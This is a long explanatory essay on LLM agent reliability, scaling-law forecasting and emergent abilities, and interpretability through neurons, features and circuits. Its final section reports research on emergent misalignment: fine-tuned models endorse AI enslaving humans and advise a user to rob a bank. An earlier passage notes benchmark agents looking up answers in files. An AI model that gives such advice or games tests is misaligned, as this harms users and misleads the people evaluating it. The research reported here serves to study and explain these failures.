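These scores don't estimate how often the models fail on everyday questions, because the team kept only prompts that at least one of several older models had failed. The comparison with people is also weaker than the title suggests. Volunteers answered 90.8% of the original prompts in the final set correctly on a single attempt without tools, a lower score than the best models achieved over the whole set. Nobody tested whether a person could get all 16 answers right.

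### When variation is useful

One objection to measuring consistency is that people sometimes want variety. A brainstorming tool that offers the same ideas every day is of little use. Rabanser and colleagues accept this objection and suggest that developers drop any measures that don't suit their product.

Variation can also improve accuracy. In a method called self-consistency, a model samples several solutions to a problem and software takes the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample has a 70% chance of being right. If the samples are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Five greedy copies of one answer would be right only 70% of the time, because they would all agree.

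The benefit is larger still when software can recognise a correct result. If a model finds a valid proof on one attempt in ten, 50 independent attempts have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one, and a proof checker can discard the rest. Pass@k is the right measure for this kind of search. An airline's assistant usually gets one attempt with each customer, and no program can reliably check everything it says, so pass^k is more relevant. A model that is excellent for proof search could therefore be unsuitable for customer service.

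### Will better models be more reliable anyway?

A more serious objection is that models will become more reliable as they become more capable, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which agents are far from reaching on realistic tasks. Until they reach it, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, like the two imaginary assistants above.

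Their evidence is too limited to answer the question. They acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they used only one harness for each. With 26 airline tasks, a single task accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. They also found that GAIA agents could sometimes look up the answers in a file or on a website, and had to prevent this for the final version. None of their models is newer than May 2026.

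Later results give the objection more support. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks that involve calling business software. The models' chances of succeeding at least once were similar, from 85.4% to 92.3%, but their chances of succeeding all five times ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The strongest models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points when they had to succeed five times instead of once, while one small model lost 26.3. The team used a temperature of 1, which makes models sample their words at random, so the strong models succeeded fairly predictably without producing repeatable text.

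Models have also improved quickly on Humanity's First Exam. The share of families in which a model would make at least one mistake fell from 16.6% for GPT-6 Astra to 7.6% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 50.3% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 26.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

On harder tasks, results still vary between attempts. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, gave GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 20 simulated worlds. The model's totals were similar, at 11, 13 and 13 worlds solved, but it solved only eight worlds every time. It failed four every time and had mixed results on the other eight. Claude Fable 5.1 had mixed results on seven. Some of this variation may come from the worlds themselves, because their random noise changed between attempts.

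On *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which sets multi-stage analytical tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 was consistent mainly because it failed the same tasks repeatedly. In one group of 48 tasks, it completed 16 on all three attempts and failed 30 on all three.

These results suggest that models become consistent at tasks well within their ability but stay inconsistent at tasks near its limits. Better models would then answer today's refund questions more dependably, but airlines would probably also give them harder cases.

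In *New Paper*, an essay on the earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they could be wrong about the future. If their trend continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable in about three years. They doubt that it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They also think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings need accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stops mattering. Even at 99.9%, an assistant with 10,000 conversations a day would get about ten wrong.

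## Do new abilities appear unpredictably as networks grow?

Training a leading AI model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers routinely train much smaller ones first and try to forecast what the large one will do. They can forecast its average error in predicting text very accurately. Forecasts of particular abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers or applying a refund rule, have been much less accurate, and researchers have argued for years about whether such abilities really appear suddenly.

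### Smooth loss

During training, developers track the network's loss. To calculate it, they take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to each token that actually came next, then average over many tokens. A network that always gives the right token a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. Raising that probability to 0.5 lowers the loss to 0.69.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the training run. The most widely used one is

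L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to small training runs.

The compute a run needs, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), is roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer splits a compute budget C optimally between N and D, the loss above E is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α + β)). When α and β are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, so ten times the compute cuts the loss above E by about 29%.

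Delphi, a series of open models, was a fair test of this method because its developers registered their forecast in advance. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, they predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, using 1/300 of the compute used to train it.

Forecasts like this depend on careful small experiments. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase a network's size much faster than its training data, so several early LLMs were trained on too little data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are unusually sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as how far each step adjusts the weights. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with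 up to 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. A scaling law therefore forecasts the loss only of well-tuned runs.

### Sudden success

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't. It argues that such abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. Krakauer and colleagues object to this use of "emergent", but it is now standard in machine learning.

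Arithmetic was a prominent example. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. The loss fell steadily over the same range. The figures include no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the rise may look steeper than it would with more models.

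A lack of improvement as models grow can also mislead researchers about what even larger models will do. Wei and colleagues describe a test called Word in Context, on which even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the test at 540 billion parameters, without the major architectural change they had proposed.

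Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring explained part of the pattern. On six tasks, small models gave steadily higher probabilities to the right answers as their size increased, even while they scored no better than chance. But Wei and colleagues thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on tasks where models only had to choose an option.

### How scoring can create a jump

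Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made the case for scoring much more forcefully. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability p^L, the same rule that Dijkstra used for a program's components. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For a ten-token answer:

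| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.9 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The share of exact answers stays near zero at first and then rises rapidly from 0.1% to 90%, but the number of wrong tokens falls much earlier, with most of the drop between the first two rows.

A small test makes new abilities seem to appear more suddenly than they do. A model that answers 0.1% of questions correctly has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test, so its score will usually be zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more arithmetic questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size.

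Multiple-choice scoring can have a similar effect. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which in this case is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the emergent abilities researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under either multiple-choice or exact-match scoring. They also chose metrics that made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly.

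As they acknowledge, their formula is an approximation because errors aren't independent. For example, one mistake in carrying can make several digits of a sum wrong. Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. The 2025 survey lists modular arithmetic and phonetic transliteration among the tasks that still showed a sharp rise when models received partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that scores on two multiple-choice exams stayed flat until training loss fell below a certain level, and that this threshold remained under the Brier score.

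Even where the choice of metric explains the jump, the stricter metric may be the one that matters. If an airline's assistant refunds £940 instead of £240, only one digit is wrong, but the airline loses £700. The airline would see the assistant's arithmetic improve suddenly, even if the accuracy of each digit had risen smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues give forecasters a better quantity to extrapolate, such as per-digit accuracy.

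### Same size, different luck

Both sides of this argument mostly relied on one training run at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used hundreds of runs. Those at each size differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data.

In one task, small transformers practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The team trained 200 models at each size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one of models that did well and one of models that failed. A second task, counting, used 250 seeds per size. Depending on which seed the team followed from size to size, the graph could show a sudden jump or a nearly straight line.

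The most common result changed abruptly from failure to success at a certain network size. But the share of addition models that scored above 20% mostly rose gradually, as did those models' average score.

Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10% for a small model, 40% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. If a developer trains one of each, the most likely result is failure, failure and success, and the developer may conclude that the skill needs a large model. There is also an 8% chance that the medium model learns the skill and the large one doesn't, which would look as though growth had destroyed it. In both cases, the probability of learning the skill rises steadily with size.

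To check whether the scoring method caused the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found both clusters.

Training LLMs from scratch hundreds of times was too expensive, so the researchers took the existing models Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and resumed training. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most copies of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with only 10% MMLU data. When scores split into two groups, the loss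 on MMLU answers also formed distinct clusters, while the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth peak.

This is weaker evidence about LLMs than 80 runs would normally provide, because the models began with identical weights except in the replaced layers. The two groups also differed mainly in whether a model had learned to answer in the required format, and many of the "successful" models knew little more than a model that guesses. Still, the result shows that models with similar loss can have different abilities. Lourie and colleagues assume that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, have the same abilities. That may hold for most abilities most of the time, but it seems to fail for a skill that only some runs acquire.

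Zhao and colleagues' results qualify both earlier positions. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a smooth quantity can lie behind a sudden jump, but here that quantity is the probability that a model learns the skill, and each individual model either has the skill or lacks it. Wei and colleagues were right that some models have abilities that others lack, but one series of models may first succeed at a larger size than the skill requires, since a smaller model with a different seed might have learned it.

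The addition experiments showed a real minimum size. One-layer models never managed the longer sums, however wide the team made them, and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Recording the seed in advance doesn't help forecast the result, because nobody knows a faster way to find out what a seed will produce than training the model. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single starting weight by around 10⁻¹⁰ could affect the result as much as replacing all of them.

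### What the network learns abruptly

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for what changes inside a network when it gains a new ability. They used Pythia, a set of open models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size.

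In one task, the model was given a sequence followed by most of the same sequence again, and had to predict the next item. The researchers counted the ability as having emerged once the right token became the most probable one. Some of the smaller models never reached this point, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. Larger models reached it sooner on average, but the timing varied with the random seed. In an individual run, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

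The jump coincided with a change in attention. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, and each head computes an attention pattern, which sets how strongly every token draws on each earlier token. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, one head attended to the previous token and another to the item that needed copying. Together, these two patterns are enough to continue a repeated sequence.

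To test whether the attention patterns caused the ability, the team ran the checkpoint from just before the jump but forced some of its heads to use the patterns from just after it, changing nothing else. Replacing the patterns one head at a time showed which heads mattered most. Replacing them in the top 16 heads together recovered most of the missing performance, so the earlier checkpoint already had nearly everything else the ability required. The result held across three further tasks, including working out which person in a sentence receives something.

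Patching moves the ability forward by only one checkpoint, usually 1,000 training steps out of 143,000. It also requires the patterns from the later checkpoint, so a developer can't use it to forecast an ability that has not yet appeared.

A synthetic task suggests why learning is so abrupt. The network receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more, each of which depends on whether three particular input bits contain an odd or even number of 1s. Knowing only two of the three doesn't help, because the answer is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The network therefore barely improves until its attention covers all three. When the researchers nudged the attention towards the right positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

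### A warning during training

If an ability depends on components that form at different times, researchers might be able to predict it by detecting the first component. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Researchers already knew that a head attending to the previous token usually forms first.

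Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. The previous-token head crossed a fixed threshold a median of 975 steps earlier, and runs in which it formed sooner also acquired induction sooner, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The training loss predicted the order of the runs equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

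Under the resulting rule, if the head crosses the threshold at step 5,000, induction should appear between steps 5,825 and 6,125. This is considerably more accurate than guessing the middle of the observed range for every run, which could be wrong by 875 steps.

Howe then committed to the rule by posting it in a public repository before training any new models. The rule was right for all ten models with a wider network and less repetition in the data, and for nine of the ten trained on a different language. It raised no false alarms for models that could not acquire induction, either because their data had no repetition or because they had only one layer.

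To defeat the rule, Howe next designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for a different reason. The warning went off in all ten models that could not learn induction. Howe removed these false alarms by requiring an early improvement in copying as well as the previous-token head. Halving the learning rate also made the gap between warning and ability 2.27 times as long, so Howe replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that the ability would arrive at about 1.19 times the training step of the warning. The new rule, also registered in advance, was right in all five runs.

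Howe acknowledges that the work covers one ability in very small models and that no third party held the registrations. Researchers don't know what precedes most of the abilities that concern them in large models. Developers of leading models usually have only one full-size run, with no blocked versions in which to count false alarms. Even in the best case, the warning comes when the model is about 84% of the way to acquiring the ability, after developers have spent most of the money needed to get there.

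### Forecasting large models before training

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. The prediction was for the average over many problems, and OpenAI noted that performance on a single problem could get worse as models grew.

A predictable trend on one benchmark doesn't guarantee one on others. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed a smooth, predictable trend on only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell, went up and down, jumped, or showed no clear trend. The set-up also mattered. One commonsense quiz had a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which differed in the number of answer options, among other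 things.

Forecasts are better when small models can already do the task a little. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and fitted a direct link between compute C and accuracy Q:

−log Q = A / C^α

If a model scores 50% and α is 0.2, for example, ten times the compute should raise the score to about 65%. The team fitted this formula to smaller runs and used it to forecast the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, but 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The formula was slightly more accurate than one with extra parameters. But the team fitted it only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so the method cannot forecast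 an ability that every small model lacks.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way around this limit. They make each problem easier by giving the model part of a worked solution, and then measure how its accuracy rises as the hint gets longer. A small model that solves nothing unaided may solve a fifth of the problems with half the solution in front of it. In the data, a longer hint has much the same effect as a larger model. The team can therefore fit one formula to compute and hint level together, then set the hint to zero and the compute to that of the large model.

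Researchers used hints to forecast how Delphi models would score on GSM8K. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, which scored near zero without hints, they predicted the score of a model with 1,000 times more compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the actual score, 25.9%. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models was 13 points too low. Over several model families and harder tests, hints reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3.

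This is the strongest evidence so far that an ability can be forecast from models that seem to lack it. The tests were retrospective, though, since the large models already existed. The largest Delphi model used 10²³ FLOPs, about a third of what GPT-3 had used in 2020. The most accurate forecast also relied on a second model that had the full solutions and influenced the small model's choice of each token. The most important limitation is that someone must first write the problems and solutions. Developers can therefore use hints to forecast when a model will solve a certain kind of problem, but not to discover abilities that nobody thought to test.

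### Changing methods

Forecasts from compute also assume that training methods stay the same. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used thousands of finished models to estimate the score that only the top 2% at each level of compute exceed. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, more than 2% of newer models exceeded the boundary because developers had learned to get more from the same initial compute.

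Much of that progress comes from reinforcement learning after the initial training, which has its own scaling curves. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), researchers fitted S-shaped curves to the early part of training, and a run of 100,000 GPU-hours closely followed the forecast. They also found that different training recipes level off at different scores, so a curve fitted to one recipe is of little use for predicting another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports reliable forecasts in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, and noisier ones in coding and planning. A factor of about two is a short range compared with the factor of 300 for Delphi's loss.

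Outsiders usually don't know how much compute a leading model will use, so they extrapolate from release dates. Their forecasts have been both too high and too low. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* cites a survey in which forecasters expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, to reach 88% by the end of 2025, but it reached 81%.

Other forecasts were too low. METR, a research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of expert human work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports a January 2026 forecast with a median estimate of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By early March that already looked clearly too conservative, as the same forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Such forecasts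 are also becoming difficult to score, because measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns.

A new method can change the trend. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecast that extended the slower trend for two years would have been 16 points too low.

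### From averages to a single run

Loss is the easiest quantity to forecast. Developers can predict it to within a fraction of a percent if they tune their small runs well and keep the method unchanged. Average scores on a known benchmark are the next easiest. Forecasts in the better studies are typically off by a few points, but developers need to check them for each benchmark and each new training method.

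The probability that a training run will produce a particular skill also seems to change smoothly with size, at least in small models. Estimating it takes dozens of runs, which nobody can afford at full scale. Developers therefore can't calculate it for a large model, and it is mostly a reason to be cautious about forecasts.

The abilities of a single training run are the hardest to forecast. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) compared LLMs with other forecasters at predicting later scores from the early part of training runs. For single runs, no forecaster consistently beat the guess that the score would stay where it was. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 beat that guess when predicting the median of many runs after seeing four of them. Howe's warnings show that single runs can be predictable in special cases, but only once training is well under way.

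An airline that buys an assistant gets a model from a single training run. Chance during that run has already determined which skills the model has, and every buyer gets the same weights, so the airline can test the assistant's refund arithmetic instead of predicting it. A newly trained version could have a lower loss and better average scores but lack a skill the airline relied on.

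## How much of a network's behaviour can be explained from inside it?

An airline's tests may show that a new AI assistant gets certain refund amounts wrong, but they won't show why. Interpretability researchers look for the reasons inside the network, and every good explanation they find reduces the unexplained behaviour that Dyson called emergent.

Anyone with the weights can trace a network's answer back through billions of multiplications. Researchers want an explanation with few enough parts for people to understand, but they disagree about what those parts should be.

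### Neurons, features and circuits

For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads add information from earlier tokens. Most neurons are in separate blocks called MLPs. A neuron computes a single number (its activation) from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. If a neuron is strongly active only when the text is about Colorado, and its vector makes words about Colorado more likely, people can understand what it does.

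Many neurons seemed to have no single description. Anthropic (2023) rejected the neuron as a natural unit for human understanding, citing one in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons.

Two neurons can represent three concepts if each concept has its own pair of activations, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the neurons' activations are −0.5 and 0.87, multiplying these by the matching numbers in each pair and adding the results gives about −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so only the second concept is present. This works as long as few concepts are present at once. But nobody could discover the concepts by studying the first neuron alone, because it takes part in all three.

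Researchers call such a pattern a feature. To find features, they often train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each internal state as a sum of a few features from a very long list. A transcoder is similar but learns to imitate what an MLP does to the stream. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) replaced the attention and MLP components in every layer of GPT-2 with transcoders.

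A circuit is a group of neurons or features whose connections produce a particular behaviour. If a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a feature for Texas may become active and then help activate one for Austin. An attribution graph maps these steps for one prompt, with an arrow for each feature's contribution to another. If the Texas feature has an activation of 3 and each unit adds 0.4 to the Austin feature, the arrow has a strength of 1.2. Researchers delete the weakest arrows to make the graph readable. A graph built from transcoders describes an imitation of the network that never matches the original exactly.

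### Testing an explanation

A graph that is easy to read can still be wrong. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard statistics found brain activity that seemed to track the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues warn that common interpretability methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

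Researchers therefore test an explanation by changing the network. They can switch a component off (ablation) or add a feature's direction to the residual stream (steering). They can also replace a component's activation with one from another prompt or another network (patching), as in the experiment that moved attention patterns between training checkpoints. If the Texas feature leads the network to answer "Austin", replacing it with a California feature should produce "Sacramento".

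*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced circuits through neurons, without transcoders. It found small groups of neurons that represented steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering these groups changed the model's answer. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

An intervention also needs a control, because damage to almost any part of a network can change its output. The usual control is to make the same change to randomly chosen components and see whether the effect is smaller.

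### Are neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had given up on neurons too soon. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share.

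The essay estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so positive and negative activations count separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

Cammarata says much of the apparent confusion comes from how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it had combined unrelated things.

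The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the auditor includes. For example, one neuron responds strongly to text about the Titanic and weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines. The figure is therefore only a rough guide, and Cammarata calls it a broad pointer.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, reached a compatible result by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron adds "John" to the output. An automated description based only on when the neuron was active didn't mention the name.

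Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that contributed one concept on some prompts and an unrelated one on others would pass their test, but Cammarata wouldn't count it as having one main job. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

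Neurons have a practical advantage over features, because researchers don't have to train a second network and account for its errors. But the dispute continues, and *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.

### How much can researchers explain?

Anthropic's researchers introduced attribution graphs for its Claude models in 2025 and said that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even on those prompts, the graphs captured only part of the computation.

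Newer figures are higher but measure something different. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in plain language. Another model then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

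That result is less impressive for a rare concept. Suppose a neuron fires in one in every 1,000 passages, and the predictions are wrong 5% of the time whether it fires or not. In 1,000 passages there will be about 50 false alarms and one real firing.

Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the network, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. So most of the network's performance at any moment depends on a fairly small share of its neurons. But small increases in loss add up over a long answer. If the loss was originally 2, it rises by 0.058 per token, which makes a typical 200-token text about 100,000 times less probable. Someone who understood only the remaining neurons might therefore predict a different answer from the one the full network writes.

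inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons the model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the larger model has so many more neurons that the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. By this measure, there is more to explain in a larger model even if each neuron is just as readable.

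Estimates for leading models are much lower. In a 2026 paper quoted by Viswanath, Anthropic says that its J-lens, a tool for reading internal activity as words, accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Understanding has no agreed unit, so his figure is best read as an expression of pessimism.

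### Why readable parts may not be enough

An engineer who knew what every neuron responds to would still be far from able to predict the network's answer. Suppose a customer with a non-refundable ticket asks an airline's assistant for a refund because of illness. A neuron for illness and a neuron for non-refundable fares both become active. Their labels are correct, but the answer depends on how strongly each one affects thousands of others in later layers. The engineer can find out the answer by running the network, just as one can find out what the R pentomino becomes in the Game of Life by running the game, even though its rule is fully known.

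An attribution graph explains a network's response to only one prompt. If a user rewords the prompt, different neurons may become active and the graph may no longer apply. To predict the new response, an engineer needs to know which parts of the explanation carry over.

A label that researchers checked against ordinary web text may also be wrong for a strange prompt, and engineers most need predictions for such prompts. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field's founders hoped to anticipate problems before they appeared in use, as well as to explain known ones.

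### A surprise from insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues discovered what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding requests, paired with answers that contained security holes and didn't warn the user. They then asked the model about things unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no such answers.

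*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear in controls where the training data contained secure code or presented the insecure code as educational. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect. It seemed to matter that the assistant was giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it.

Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a list of possible results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. At that point the behaviour was emergent by both of Dyson's definitions, since nobody had predicted it or could explain it.

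OpenAI soon found a partial explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) began by showing that the effect wasn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, and each set made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Training on correct advice about the same subjects did not make the model misaligned.

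Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare the model's internal states before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each one. Ten controlled misalignment most strongly, and the most effective of these was a "toxic persona" feature, which is normally active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave much better.

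This suggests how narrow training can have such a broad effect. GPT-4o had learned from its original training text to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. Strengthening a villain character is an easy way to make bad advice more probable, so fine-tuning does that, which also makes the villain's other habits more probable. An experiment with reinforcement learning supports this account. When the researchers rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, it became misaligned without seeing any examples of bad advice, and its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

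*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four open models. Steering a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for the likely source of these features, they found many stories about villains and domination.

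The explanation is still incomplete. Wang and colleagues found that different training sets produced different mixtures of bad behaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of those mixtures. They suggest that a fuller explanation may require tracing circuits.

### Looking for the circuit

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made some progress in explaining misaligned behaviour from inside a network. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, each on a different kind of harmful advice. For each copy, they compared internal states on aligned and misaligned answers to 50 prompts, then looked for attention heads that pushed the network towards the misaligned state. Of the top five heads they chose from 368 in each copy, three were the same in all copies.

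To test whether these heads mattered, the researchers replaced the heads' contributions with the original model's while the fine-tuned model answered nine other prompts. As a control, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Harmful training data | No change | Chosen heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
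| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The chosen heads clearly contribute to the behaviour, especially in the second and third models, where replacing them removed about three-quarters of the misaligned answers. They account for much less of the behaviour in the medical model. All three models started from the same network, so the result may not hold for other networks.

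Other results suggest that some earlier findings were oversimplified. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. At first, training on 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign the model and protect it against further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. Earlier work had also linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden change in the fine-tuned weights, but the researchers found that the two didn't consistently occur together.

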